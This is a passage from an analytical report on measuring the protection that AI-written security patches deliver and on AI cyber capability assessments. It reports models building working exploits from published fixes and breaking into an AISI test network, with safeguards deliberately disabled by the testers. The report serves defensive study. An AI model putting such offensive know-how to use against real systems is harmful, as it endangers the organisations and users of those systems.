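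Here δ is the rate at which defenders discover a flaw, μ − γ is their spare patching capacity, and κ is the rate at which the number of attackers grows. If δ is 0.5 a week and κ is 0.6, no increase in μ helps, because some flaws stay undiscovered for so long that attackers multiply without limit. Real attackers don't multiply forever, and the unlimited growth disappears in a second version of the model, where their interest fades. The rule about the slower step is more useful than the result about unlimited growth, but the slower step isn't always installation. When the researchers gave attackers and defenders the same proportional boost from AI, patching kept up and discovery fell behind. Their model also treats patching as a single step, so it can't separate writing a fix from installing it.

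Installing patches faster also carries risks. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reported that a spokesperson for US Senator Mark Warner's team linked badly applied patches for AI-found flaws to a series of outages in November 2026, which affected several banks and an internal communications system at the National Security Agency. Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors to work on such patches, in addition to 3,000 of its own staff. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance said that staff don't always have time to test every update fully, because there are so many and attackers can exploit known flaws.

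The link to patching is less certain for the other outages that month. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, described problems that seemed to come from routine updates, security patches or other malfunctions. The US administration said it had no sign that the latest ones were connected. But if even some of the outages came from rushed patches, part of the 43 days in the example is useful testing. A company that skipped that testing would reduce its risk of attack but increase its risk of breaking its own systems.

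The premise therefore seems right for 2026, but whether it stays right depends on what companies automate next. An AI system that tested updates well enough for administrators to trust them could save more time than one that wrote perfect patches, but none of the patching benchmarks would score that work.

### Exploits on benchmarks also stop short of harm

A defender of patching benchmarks could reply that a high exploit score overstates harm in roughly the way that a high patch score overstates protection. Besides exploiting a flaw, a real attacker must find a target that runs the vulnerable version, get past its other defences, avoid notice and turn the access into money or secrets. Murphy and Stone argue that, before AI, attacks were rare compared with the number of vulnerable organisations mainly because skilled attackers were scarce and law enforcement deterred some of them. Attackers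 are known to have used only 1.3% of the AI-discovered flaws that VulnCheck examined.

The comparison fails because an attacker needs far less success than a defender. A company that has patched 495 of its 500 machines has finished 99% of the work, but an attacker needs only one of the other five. The same is true of flaws within a program. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues point out that in a file server, an attacker needs one piece of code that builds a file path from unchecked user input, while the defender has to find and fix every such piece without switching off downloads.

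This difference is greatest inside a single network, where an attacker can use one compromised machine to reach the rest. Partial adoption is worth more across society, because a company that patched before WannaCry was immune to it regardless of how many others had patched. Raising adoption from 50% to 60% of companies therefore protects people even though attackers still have plenty of targets.

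According to *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026), attackers will also accept many failed attempts if each one is cheap, because a few successes are enough for a profit. An exploit that fails nine times in ten may still be valuable, but an update that breaks one machine in ten is a disaster. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that defenders in critical sectors find it hard to adopt AI tools because there are no standard ways to check their quality, while attackers don't have to wait for such standards. Attackers can also confirm that an exploit works by running it, whereas a patch that stops one attack may leave others open.

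Some evidence suggests that how researchers score defence can affect whether attackers or defenders seem to be ahead. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) describes 23 contests between attacking and defending AI agents. The defenders patched 54.3% of the vulnerabilities, while the attackers gained initial access in 28.3% of cases, a statistically significant lead for defence. Once defenders also had to keep services available and prevent every intrusion, the lead was no longer significant. Counting patches alone therefore made the defenders look better. The paper calls the result under the stricter criteria an equilibrium, but 23 contests are too few to show that the sides were equal.

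A model that scores higher on patching may also be better at attacking. Carlini and colleagues say that the same improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy made Claude Mythos Preview better at both patching and exploiting vulnerabilities. Given only a CVE number and the identifier of the commit that fixed the vulnerability, the model wrote working exploits without human help, including one in under a day for less than $2,000. If attackers and defenders both have the model, attackers can use its exploits right away, while defenders' patches must first be reviewed, released and installed.

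### A dangerous transition followed by safer software

Anthropic and Google both expect defenders to gain the advantage eventually, after a dangerous period. Carlini and colleagues compare language models with fuzzers, the kind of tool that OSS-Fuzz runs. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but they are now an important defensive tool. In the long run, the researchers expect defenders to use AI to fix bugs before code ships. Until then, they advise administrators to turn on automatic updates where possible and treat updates that contain security fixes as urgent.

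Google's version, in deSouza (2026), *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, is similar. It predicts that code will become harder to exploit than ever, but only after a "critical window of risk" in which attackers use AI against software that nobody has hardened yet. It warns that companies patching at human speed can't keep up, and recommends connecting vulnerability scanners directly to automated repair. Google sells such tools, and Anthropic sells models used in other such tools, so both gain if companies accept this advice.

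The comparison with fuzzers is better evidence for the long-run prediction than for when it will come true. A fuzzer finds a crash, but a person still has to write the exploit. Mythos Preview can do both, so attackers may gain more from it than they did from fuzzers. The transition will also continue after new code becomes safe, because old code stays in use for years. How long it lasts depends largely on how quickly organisations update or replace the software they already run, which no patching benchmark measures.

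Murphy and Stone think the long-run prediction doesn't apply to most companies, though they don't reject it. They draw on Garfinkel and Dafoe, who found that extra investment by both sides first helps attackers and later helps defenders. When both sides invest little, attackers can easily find flaws that the defender has missed, but with enough investment the defender can find nearly all of them, because a given system has a limited number. A trailing-edge company that spends little on security never reaches the second stage, however good the available tools become. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) extends the argument to countries, and adds that a country can lose access to the best AI models if another government restricts it.

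Steinhauer expects discoveries to peak and then fall as developers fix the underlying problems. Publicly disclosed vulnerabilities passed 100,000 for the year on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025, but Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, saw signs that month that the flood of AI-prompted patches had peaked (Hendrix and Faler, 2026, *Bugmageddon?*). Even if Torvalds is right, organisations will still be installing this year's fixes long after the number of new ones starts to fall.

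## Calculating the protection that a fix delivers

How much a fix protects depends on how many machines get it, how soon they get it, and how likely attackers were to hit them in the meantime. An analyst can combine these in a single number, exposure. For each day, the analyst multiplies the number of installations that are still vulnerable by the chance that somebody successfully attacks any one of them, and then adds up the days:

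exposure = Σ V(t) × h(t)

V(t) is the number of vulnerable installations on day t, and h(t) is the chance that each one is successfully attacked that day. If a company has 100 vulnerable machines for three days and 60 for two more, its total exposure is 420 machine-days. If each machine's daily chance is 0.1%, the company should expect 0.42 successful attacks.

The value of a fix is the exposure it removes compared with what would have happened without it. A faulty patch removes none, because machines that install it still count as vulnerable. A score calculated this way is a deployment-adjusted metric, since it depends on both whether the fix works and whether it reaches machines.

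Security companies and researchers have published versions of most of these parts, but none of the measures below combines them all. The combined formula is an illustration, not an established standard. The numbers in the examples are invented unless a source is named.

### Risk Mass and Average Window of Exposure

Qualys defines Risk Mass as the number of vulnerable machines multiplied by the number of days each stays exposed. If staff take one day to fix a flaw on 400 machines, its Risk Mass is 400 exposure-days. If they take 100 days, it is 40,000, though a count of closed vulnerabilities would be the same in both cases.

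The company's main example is Follina, a 2022 flaw in a Microsoft support tool that attackers could trigger with a Word document. The average affected organisation had about 400 vulnerable machines:

| Period | Exposure-days | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days of attacks before disclosure | 12,000 | 36% |
| Disclosure to day 23 | 6,200 | 19% |
| After day 23 | 14,600 | 44% |

The first 12,000 exposure-days accrued before anyone had a patch to install, but faster installation could have prevented many of the last 14,600, which came from about 170 machines that were still vulnerable on day 23. Fifteen of them were still vulnerable after a year.

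Risk Mass counts every machine-day equally, so it has no equivalent of h(t). Before disclosure, a few groups used Follina against chosen targets, such as Tibetan organisations. Ransomware groups adopted it much later. For an ordinary company, a day of exposure was probably more dangerous after ransomware groups adopted it than before disclosure.

Qualys's Average Window of Exposure (AWE) is the average time from the first working exploit until machines are patched. For Follina it was 85 days, of which 30 were before disclosure and 55 after. Dividing the Risk Mass by the 400 machines gives 82 days, so the two measures provide nearly the same information. For a flaw in the file-compression program WinRAR, attackers had an exploit 110 days before disclosure and organisations took an average of 137 days after disclosure to patch, which gives an AWE of 247 days.

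Qualys' product documentation, *Exploitability and Exposure Metrics*, defines AWE differently from the report. It starts counting when the CVE is published, so WinRAR's AWE would be 137 days. It then subtracts the time attackers needed to produce an exploit, here minus 110 days, and calls the result the Remediation Efficiency Gap. That gap is the 247 days that the report calls AWE. Anyone comparing two AWE figures has to check which definition each one uses.

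### Academic equivalents

Several academic measures partly overlap with this calculation. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) describes a framework in which an organisation's "time of exposure" runs from when a solution exists to when the organisation applies it. This excludes attacks before the fix, such as those in the first 30 days of Follina. *Analyses Of Two End-User Software Vulnerability Exposure Metrics* proposes measuring a product's average number of active vulnerabilities and its number of vulnerability-free days. Both metrics depend on when the vendor fixes a flaw, so neither would change if no customer installed the fix.

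*How Open Should Open Source Be?* (Barth, Li and colleagues, 2011) came closer to Risk Mass. It calculated the area between full adoption and the curve of Firefox 3 users installing an update, stopping at 80% adoption because the curve flattened there after about ten days. The average was 3.4 exposed days, but only for the 80% who updated first. If the other 20% had kept the old version for a year, the average for all users would have been about 76 days.

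In *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, Lohn and Jackson (2022) also accounted for attackers by multiplying the share of machines without a patch by the chance that an exploit exists. They estimated both from earlier studies. The resulting share of machines open to a working exploit peaked at 41% after 55 days and was still 8.5% after a year.

Cosandal and colleagues instead calculate the expected number of exploits before a flaw is patched:

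D = E[∫₀ᵀ θ n(t) dt]

Here n(t) is the expected number of attackers working on the flaw, θ is the rate at which each one exploits it, and T is the time until the patch. This is a fuller model of h(t), but it has no adoption curve because T is a single date for the whole system.

| Part of the calculation | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Vulnerable machines times days | Qualys, as Risk Mass |
| Average exposed days per installation | Qualys, as AWE; Barth and colleagues |
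| Unpatched share times the chance of an exploit | Lohn and Jackson |
| Changing numbers of attackers | Cosandal and colleagues |
| All of these in one formula, with weights for important machines | Illustration |

### A worked example

Suppose attacks on a flaw start five days after the fix comes out, and users install the fix with a median delay of 43 days. The simplest adoption curve is exponential, which means that each remaining machine has the same chance of getting the fix every day, however long it has already waited. With a median of m days, the share of machines still vulnerable on day t is

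S(t) = 2^(−t/m)

If the attack rate is constant from day 5, the exposed days per installation are the area under this curve from then on:

∫₅^∞ 2^(−t/m) dt = (m / ln 2) × 2^(−5/m)

For m = 43, this is 62.0 × 0.923, or about 57 days. For m = 21.5, it is 31.0 × 0.851, or about 26 days. Halving the median removes 54% of the exposure. The reduction is slightly more than half because 15% of machines have the fix before the attacks begin, up from 8%.

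The analyst estimates the number of successful attacks by multiplying the exposed days by the number of installations and the daily chance of a successful attack on each one. With 10,000 installations and a daily chance of 0.01%, the slower schedule leads to about 57 successful attacks and the faster one to about 26.

### Machines that never get the fix

Now suppose that 10% of installations are never patched, while the other 90% still follow the 43-day curve. The total has to stop somewhere, since those machines would otherwise add exposure forever. Over the first year it is

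0.1 × 360 + 0.9 × ∫₅³⁶⁵ 2^(−t/43) dt = 36 + 51 = 87 days

The unpatched tenth accounts for 41% of the total exposure. It accounts for nearly all the exposure in the second year, when it adds 36.5 days per installation. The median for completed installations alone would be 43 days with or without this group.

Halving the median for the other 90% lowers the one-year figure from 87 days to 60, a reduction of 32%, compared with 54% when everybody eventually installs the fix. The larger the group that never patches, the less a company gains by speeding up everyone else.

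The Linux kernel branches for Android are a more extreme case. Shehada and Qian found that 196 of 397 flaw-branch pairs had no fix and had already been exposed for an average of 203.8 days, compared with 117.0 days across all 397 pairs. Multiplying each count by its average shows that the unfixed pairs make up about 86% of the total exposure so far, and their share is still growing. These totals don't reflect how many phones run each branch.

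### When writing the fix faster helps

The project in the earlier example of instant writing needs 34 days to get from a report to a release, four of them to write the fix. Suppose again that it keeps everything private until the release, and that users then install the fix with a median delay of 43 days. If an AI system writes the fix instantly, the release comes four days earlier. What that is worth depends on when attackers learn of the flaw:

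| What attackers know | Exposed days, normal writing | Exposed days, instant writing | Saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| They knew the flaw before the report | 96.0 | 92.0 | 4.0 |
| They have a 1% chance each day of finding it before release | 63.8 | 62.6 | 1.2 |
| They learn of it from the released fix, and attack five days later | 57.2 | 57.2 | 0 |

In the top row, every machine is open to attack throughout the 34 days, so each day saved adds a full day of protection. In the bottom row, an earlier release also brings the attacks forward, so the two changes cancel out.

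The middle row takes a little more work. If attackers find the flaw at a rate r per day, and the release is L days away, the expected number of days they can use it before the release is

L − (1 − e^(−rL)) / r

With r = 0.01, this is 5.2 days for L = 34 and 4.1 days for L = 30. Attackers who already know about the flaw also don't need the five days after the release to prepare, which adds 1.4 days in the slower case and 1.2 days in the faster one.

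Halving the installation time saves about 31 days in every row. Lohn and Jackson reached a similar conclusion from different data. In their model, eliminating patch-writing time had only a small effect, while making installation five times faster had a much larger one. They modelled only the 22% of flaws that became public before a patch existed, which are the flaws where writing patches faster should help most.

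If a project has merged a fix in public, as DCMTK's developers had, releasing it faster can matter even when writing it faster doesn't. Barth and colleagues estimated that an attacker who examined the two most suspicious Firefox changes each day would have gained 148 extra days of vulnerability over a 229-day period. They advised Mozilla to keep security fixes private until release.

### Whether attackers would have found the flaw

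The value of a fix also depends on what would have happened if nobody had reported the flaw. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, compared publishing a flaw along with its fix to keeping quiet about it. Publication leads to some attacks on slow patchers, with a cost of C_pub. If the finder keeps quiet, there is a probability p that an attacker finds the flaw later. That attacker and a few others then exploit it in private, at a cost of C_priv, until it becomes public anyway. Publishing reduces the expected cost only if

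p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

In the worked example, C_pub is 57 exposed days. Rescorla cited estimates that private exploitation lasts about a month. If private attackers are as active as public ones, C_priv is 30, and a flaw is worth publishing only if p exceeds 57/87, or 66%. If they are a tenth as active, p has to exceed 95%. The faster installation schedule lowers the 66% threshold to 47%, so quick installation also makes more flaws worth publishing.

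Rescorla assumed that people find flaws in random order, which makes it unlikely that two people will find the same flaw soon. AI tools have weakened that assumption. Bagnall (2026) wrote in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that perhaps a third of valid security bugs in Samba, a file-sharing program Bagnall helps develop, were reported more than once. Linus Torvalds complained of "different people finding the same things with the same tools", according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports*.

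Cheap models can often repeat a discovery too. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) tested ten small or inexpensive models on 95 flaws that the security company AISLE found with AI. The best model found 65 of them in four attempts. Three cheaper models, with twelve attempts split among them, found 70 for a total of $66. But the researchers told the models which files to examine, while an attacker would have to search the whole project. The models also did much worse on C, the language of many of the most widely used system programs. The median model found 31% of the flaws in C code, compared with 81% in JavaScript.

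The duplicate reports don't give a value for p, because they came from people who wanted the bugs fixed. Samba's figure of one-third probably underestimates rediscovery over the life of the software, since duplicates mostly arrive in the short time before a fix. For many flaws, that figure supports using the middle row of the table, where writing fixes faster helps a little.

### Sensitivity to the adoption curve

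Real adoption curves usually fall faster than an exponential at first and more slowly later, because careful owners patch early and the remaining machines are harder to patch. In Qualys's curve for exploited flaws in 2024–25, about 86% of cases were open when CISA listed the flaw, and about half were still open 18 days later. An exponential curve with an 18-day median would give an average of 26 exposed days per case.

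Joining Qualys's published points with straight lines gives about 70 days of exposure per case over the year. About half of that exposure came after day 91, when only a fifth of cases were still open. The last point on the curve, 9.0% open at day 364, is uncertain because Qualys could track flaws listed late in the year only briefly. Qualys warns that this can make the end of the curve look slightly better than it was, so the true total may be higher. Replacing the 9.0% with the previous year's 5.1% would still give 66 days, far more than the median.

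*A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) found a similar pattern upstream, in ARVO, a dataset of open-source flaws. Patching times were heavy-tailed, meaning that very long delays were much more common than an exponential curve would predict, so a large backlog tended to persist for a long time. For data like these, an analyst should add up the measured curve instead of fitting an exponential to its median.

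### Sensitivity to the attack rate

The worked example assumed that attacks continue at a constant rate from day 5. The rate could instead fall as attackers move on, or rise as more of them obtain the exploit. The table weights each day by its attack rate, so a day with twice as many attacks as day 5 counts as two days.

| Attack rate after day 5 | Median of 43 days | Median of 21.5 days | Exposure removed |
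|---|---|---|---|
| Halves every 14 days | 14 | 10 | 26% |
| Constant | 57 | 26 | 54% |
| Doubles every 60 days | 202 | 41 | 80% |

If most attacks come in the first two weeks, halving the installation time achieves much less, because even the faster schedule is too slow. Cosandal and colleagues cite a 2026 campaign against PaperCut, a print-management program, in which an attacker used hundreds of AI agents. The agents first broke in after less than four hours, and the campaign compromised at least 440 installations. For a flaw like that, protection depends on the share of machines that get the fix on the first day.

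If the attack rate doubles faster than the number of vulnerable machines halves, the long tail becomes the most dangerous part of the curve. Cosandal and colleagues also found that when defenders divide a fixed total capacity between finding flaws and patching them, expected exploits are lowest when the discovery rate equals the spare patching capacity. This holds for any attack pattern that doesn't depend on how long the flaw stays open. With a total capacity of 12 a week and 8 new flaws arriving each week, the best split is 2 for discovery and 10 for patching, which leaves 2 to spare.

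Exposure also depends on when attacks begin. If they begin on day 80, exposure is 17 days with the 43-day median and about 2 days with the 21.5-day median. On the slower schedule, 28% of the machines are still vulnerable on day 80, but Qualys's Remediation Efficiency Gap doesn't reflect this. The average machine gets its fix after 62 days, so the gap is 62 − 80, or −18 days, and Qualys interprets a negative gap as patching faster than attackers can produce exploits. Machines patched early bring down the average, but they don't protect the ones patched late.

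The calculation also has to account for the many flaws that nobody is known to attack. If a flaw has a 1% chance of ever being attacked, the expected exposure in the worked example falls from 57 days to 0.6. Fixing one flaw that attackers are certain to use therefore provides as much protection as fixing a hundred of these, even if all of them have the same Risk Mass.

### Sensitivity to workarounds

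A workaround lowers the chance of attack without changing the number of unpatched machines. If half of the installations add a filter that blocks 80% of attacks, and do so before attacks start, exposure falls by 40%, from 57 days to 34. Halving the patch's installation time then saves 18 days of exposure instead of 31, because the filter already blocks some of the attacks that the patch would have stopped.

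A filter can also make the patch seem less urgent to staff. If they take twice as long to install it, a median of 86 days, a machine without the filter would have 119 exposed days. The filter has to block at least 52% of attacks to make up for the delay. An analyst will therefore exaggerate the value of the patch by leaving workarounds out, and may miss a growing risk by counting a filtered machine as safe.

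### Why one average can hide the most valuable targets

A company might patch its 1,000 laptops with a median delay of 7 days and its 10 servers with a median delay of 125 days. If patching follows an exponential curve in both groups, the average laptop is exposed for 10 days and the average server for 180. The average over all 1,010 machines is 12 days, which looks good because nearly all of them are laptops.

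If a break-in on a server does 100 times as much damage as one on a laptop, the analyst can give each server a weight of 100. The weighted average is 95 days, and the servers account for 95% of the exposure. The choice of average changes which improvement looks best:

| Improvement | Simple average falls by | Weighted average falls by |
|---|---|---|
| Patch laptops twice as fast | 42% | 3% |
| Patch servers twice as fast | 8% | 47% |

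A manager who has to lower the simple average would work on the laptops, though almost all of the potential damage is on the servers. Qualys warns against one blended figure for laptops, edge devices and infrastructure. The weight of 100 is a guess, and a server that gives access to the rest of the network could need a much higher one. Publishing a separate figure for each group avoids having to choose a weight.

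Rescorla expected attackers to prefer valuable machines and owners to fix those machines relatively quickly. If so, a simple average across all machines would overstate the danger to the valuable ones. But the long delays Qualys reported for application servers and network equipment suggest that many owners fix valuable machines more slowly, probably because interrupting them costs more.

Valuable targets also face attackers who don't depend on slow patching. *Software Updates Strategies* (2022) compared how well different update policies protect against campaigns run between 2008 and 2020 by advanced persistent threats, which are well-resourced groups that pursue chosen targets. About one campaign in four could still compromise a target that installed every update immediately. If the target took a month to react to known flaws, 61% to 67% of campaigns could compromise it.

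## Counting deployment in AI capability assessments

Some attacks succeed even against networks that install every update immediately, while others work only on machines that lack a particular patch. It is therefore hard to judge how dangerous an AI model is from its hacking score without knowing how well patched the target was. A score for writing fixes is just as hard to interpret without knowing how many machines would receive them.

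### How assessments describe their targets

OpenAI rates a model as Critical, its highest level of cyber capability, if the model can find and build working zero-day exploits of every severity in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new attack from start to finish on a hardened target, given only a broad goal. Both conditions concern attack, and neither specifies how up to date the target's patches must be. "Hardened" could describe a network that installed last week's updates or one three months behind. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's system card of 17 November rates both GPT-6.2 models as Critical.

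Two outside tests of GPT-6 Astra show why "hardened" needs a definition. The security company Irregular reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model consistently found and exploited serious vulnerabilities but had no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a network it considered hardened, and the model broke into it in every completed run. The two networks may have had different patches or monitoring, or the testers may have given the model different amounts of time. Without a common way of describing targets, nobody can tell which of these mattered.

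Tests that use already public fixes have much clearer targets. In Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Claude Mythos Preview studied 18 recent Firefox security patches and built eight exploits that could run an attacker's code. From 21 patches to the Windows kernel, whose source code is not public, it built eight attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. These exploits threaten only machines without the patch, so an analyst can use an adoption curve to estimate how many machines are at risk on a given day.

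Sometimes even careful users can't install a fix because it hasn't shipped yet. Epoch AI, a research group, gave GLM 5.3 some fixes that Mozilla had published in Firefox's code but not yet shipped. GLM 5.3 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download, run and modify it. Using about $1,000 of computing, it identified the flaws and built an attack that could read a victim's files and steal saved passwords as soon as the victim loaded a web page (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*). The attack worked against six recent Firefox releases. An assessment that counted exposure only from the day of the release would miss this danger.

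| Assessment | Target | How well patched |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Critical threshold | Hardened real-world systems | Not defined |
| AISI's The Last Ones | Simulated company network | Deliberately vulnerable |
| AISI's Zero Energy | Simulated company network with no planted way in | Updates from before September 2026 |
| Anthropic's n-day test | Firefox and the Windows kernel | Without the patch that the model studied |
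| Epoch AI's Firefox test | Six recent releases | Fix public, but not yet shipped |

### The December 2026 network test

The Last Ones and Zero Energy are cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model must plan an attack and carry out every step itself. The Last Ones has about 20 machines and a planted 32-step route that AISI thinks would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI planted no route in Zero Energy. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes an enterprise network whose builders had worked through likely threats and put the design through a security review.

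The network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive research. It has separate Windows account systems for its corporate, management and research sections, encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated computer for administrators, and software on the machines that watches for attacks. Each model started on a computer with a connection to the network but no login. It had to recover the hash, or scrambled form, of the password for the research section's main administrator account. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) and Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, give these results:

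| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Both Astra models did original security research. They formed hypotheses about the services they found, designed experiments to test those hypotheses, and built or repaired their own tools. They also benefited from a router that AISI had misconfigured, which let them fake connections from inside the network and reach protected services without first breaking into the machines at the network's edge.

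No vendor patch could have fixed that router, because the fault was in its settings, which an administrator had to correct. A company could therefore install every security update on the day of its release, have almost no exposure to known flaws, and still leave an attacker a way in. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded to the test by advising organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet as well as to patch within hours.

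The test doesn't show that a fully updated network would have fallen too. The machines' updates dated from before September, and AISI had turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects login secrets, because it worked poorly in the simulation. AISI had also disabled the models' own safeguards against hacking. No security team was watching. In a median run, one would have had more than 15 hours to notice GPT-6.2 Astra and disconnect it, so a test with active defenders might have ended differently.

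A deployment-adjusted metric for patches would therefore cover only part of defence. An assessment of the rest would have to count corrected settings, detected intrusions and the time staff take to shut an attacker out. For the patching part, researchers could choose among four designs, which differ greatly in cost:

| Design | What it measures | Main cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount a benchmark score by a past adoption curve | Expected protection from a correct fix | A few hours of analysis | Any effect of the model on the later steps |
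| Give the model a simulated fleet to update | Ability to backport, test, install and undo a fix | Months of building | Real approvals, forgotten machines and suppliers |
| Follow real fixes | Protection that reached machines | Months of waiting, and access to private data | What would have happened without AI |
| Compare operations teams with and without AI | The improvement that AI caused | Many teams and much staff time | Effects outside the teams and the period studied |

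### Discounting a benchmark score

The simplest way to count deployment is to multiply the share of fixes a model gets right by the share of installations that would have them by a given date. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol solved 59.2% of the tasks in PatchBench. Moody's found a median of 87 days for patching exploited flaws. If adoption is exponential with that median, 21% of installations have a fix after 30 days and 51% after 90. The adjusted score is then about 13% at 30 days and 30% at 90.

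These numbers are a useful warning to anyone who reads 59.2% as a forecast of protection, but they add no information about the model, because every model's score shrinks by the same factor. The ranking stays the same, and a developer can raise a model's discounted score only by getting it to write more correct diffs.

The method becomes more informative if the adoption curve varies with the kind of fix. A small repair release reaches many npm packages without further work, while a fix that comes with a new major version may not. An analyst could use a faster curve for patches that apply cleanly to every supported version and a slower one for patches that somebody has to backport. This requires adoption data for each kind of fix, but most published curves combine all kinds.

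### A simulated fleet

A longer benchmark could start where the present ones stop, by giving the agent a correct diff and a network of simulated machines running several versions of the program. The agent would have to backport the diff, test it, install it in stages, and roll it back wherever it broke something. A simulated attacker could start attacking the machines at a time the agent doesn't know.

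Suppose 50 of 1,000 machines run an old printing program that crashes the machine after the update. One agent updates all 1,000 on the first day. The 50 machines crash and stay down for a day until the agent removes the update. They are then vulnerable for nine more days, until a version that works with the printing program is ready. The total is 50 machine-days of outage and 450 of exposure.

A more careful agent updates 100 machines first, and five of them crash. It works out why, and a day later updates the 855 others that don't have the printing program. This causes only 5 machine-days of outage, but 1,350 machine-days of exposure. If each exposed machine has a 0.01% daily chance of being successfully attacked, the hasty agent did better only if an attack does more than 500 times as much harm as a machine being down for a day. Both agents would get full marks on a benchmark that grades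 the diff.

Some cyber ranges already score parts of this work. Documentation from Alias Robotics, a security company, lists vulnerabilities patched, service uptime, incident response time and correct configuration changes as metrics. None of these measures exposure. For example, an agent that patches 40 flaws on the last day gets the same patch count as one that patches them on the first. But a range that records when each patch was applied has the data to calculate exposure.

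Such a test takes a lot of work to build. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy and expected it to stay difficult for some time, but two models solved it the first time AISI used it. A test that scores a fleet in machine-days might stay useful for longer than a range with a single goal, because an agent that updates every machine can still improve by doing it sooner or with fewer crashes.

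The simulation would be least realistic where real delays are longest. A simulated manager approves the maintenance window when it is programmed to. The designers have to add any server that nobody is supposed to know about, and they may not think of the ways real companies lose track of things. A good score would show that a model can do the technical work of deployment if people let it.

### Following real fixes

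Researchers can avoid guessing about organisations by tracking real fixes until they reach the machines that need them. AISI came close to this when it used several AI models over two weeks to look for security mistakes in a test copy of its own research platform. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* reports how many findings the models produced and what happened to them.

The simplest method was to have a model read the platform's source code. It produced the most reports rated high or critical, but many described deliberate design choices or problems that another part of the system already prevented. AISI's most experienced engineers spent so long sorting the reports that this method used more human time than any other.

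AISI got more useful results by letting agents attack the running system and by having a security researcher direct a model interactively. Both methods uncovered a five-step attack that would let an ordinary user reach other people's data. One model found it for less than £150, and model time for the whole project cost less than £1,000. AISI's engineers then fixed the problem.

The exercise covers every step from finding a flaw to removing it, but only for one organisation. AISI wrote and runs the platform, so it didn't have to wait for upstream maintainers or customers. It didn't publish how long each repair took. The exercise also had no comparison group, and the engineers might have found some of the flaws anyway, although AISI thought a routine review was unlikely to catch the five-step attack.

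Anthropic's public dashboard tracks thousands of bug reports, but only as far as the upstream patch. A scanning company such as Qualys, which has data from inside companies, could track the fixes further. Garrity identified 442 CVEs that came from Anthropic's work, and Qualys could use its records to plot how many affected machines had each fix every week. It would need to include machines that were still vulnerable, and its customers are probably better at patching than most organisations. Even so, this would be the first measurement to connect Anthropic's large-scale AI bug finding to installed fixes, and much of the data may already exist.

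### Trials with operations teams

To measure how much faster AI made defenders, researchers would need a controlled trial. They would give an AI system to randomly chosen operations teams and compare those teams' patching speed with that of the other teams. Simulations and records of real fixes cannot isolate the effect of AI in this way.

A formula from medical trials gives a rough idea of the size. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, two equal groups together need about

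31.4 / (ln r)²

completed installations, where r is how many times faster the AI group patches. If AI doubles the rate, which would cut a 43-day median to 21.5 days, 66 installations are enough. If it raises the rate by 20%, which would cut the median to 36 days, the trial needs about 945.

The formula assumes that each installation is independent, which is wrong when one administrator updates 300 machines with one command. Researchers therefore have to count teams instead, and a trial might need dozens of them. They could save money by giving each team AI help for some fixes and not for others. But if AI saves a team ten hours, its staff may spend those hours on the fixes without AI help, which would shrink the measured difference between the two groups of fixes.

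Help Net Security's *HTB AI Range benchmarks the safety and limits of autonomous security agents* describes a range launched by Hack The Box, a security-training company, in which AI agents and human operators work on the same exercises. This compares people with AI agents, but a hospital deciding whether to buy an AI tool needs to know how its own staff would do with and without it. AISI's December test also lacks this kind of evidence, because it measured what the models did alone and not how much they would help a human attacker.

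### Early access for defenders

Deployment matters most directly to AI companies' existing policy of giving defenders a powerful model before everyone else. Anthropic did this with Project Glasswing. OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, gives approved security users a version of GPT-6.2 Astra that refuses fewer hacking requests. The aim is to fix flaws before attackers get a model that can find them. How well the policy works depends on how long the head start lasts and how many machines get the fixes in that time.

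The head start lasts roughly until open-weight models catch up, because their developers can't monitor users, withdraw the models or stop people from removing the safeguards. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap between open-weight and leading closed models at four to seven months. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, matched a closed model from February on short hacking tasks and one from November 2025 on cyber ranges. In 2025, AISI measured gaps of six to ten months.

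Other estimates are similar. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, also found GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities similar to those of the February model, Claude Opus 4.6. Barry later estimated a lag of six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3 in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. AISI warned that its result doesn't predict how soon open models will match the large jump that came with April's Mythos Preview.

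Take four months as 120 days and seven months as 210. With Moody's median of 87 days and an exponential adoption curve, 62% of installations have the fix after 120 days and 81% after 210. But this counts only flaws whose fix comes out on the first day of early access. Defenders need time to find flaws, and maintainers need time to repair them. If the fixes instead come out at a steady rate throughout the period, the average share with the fix at the end is much lower:

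| Median installation time | When fixes come out | After 120 days | After 210 days |
|---|---|---|---|
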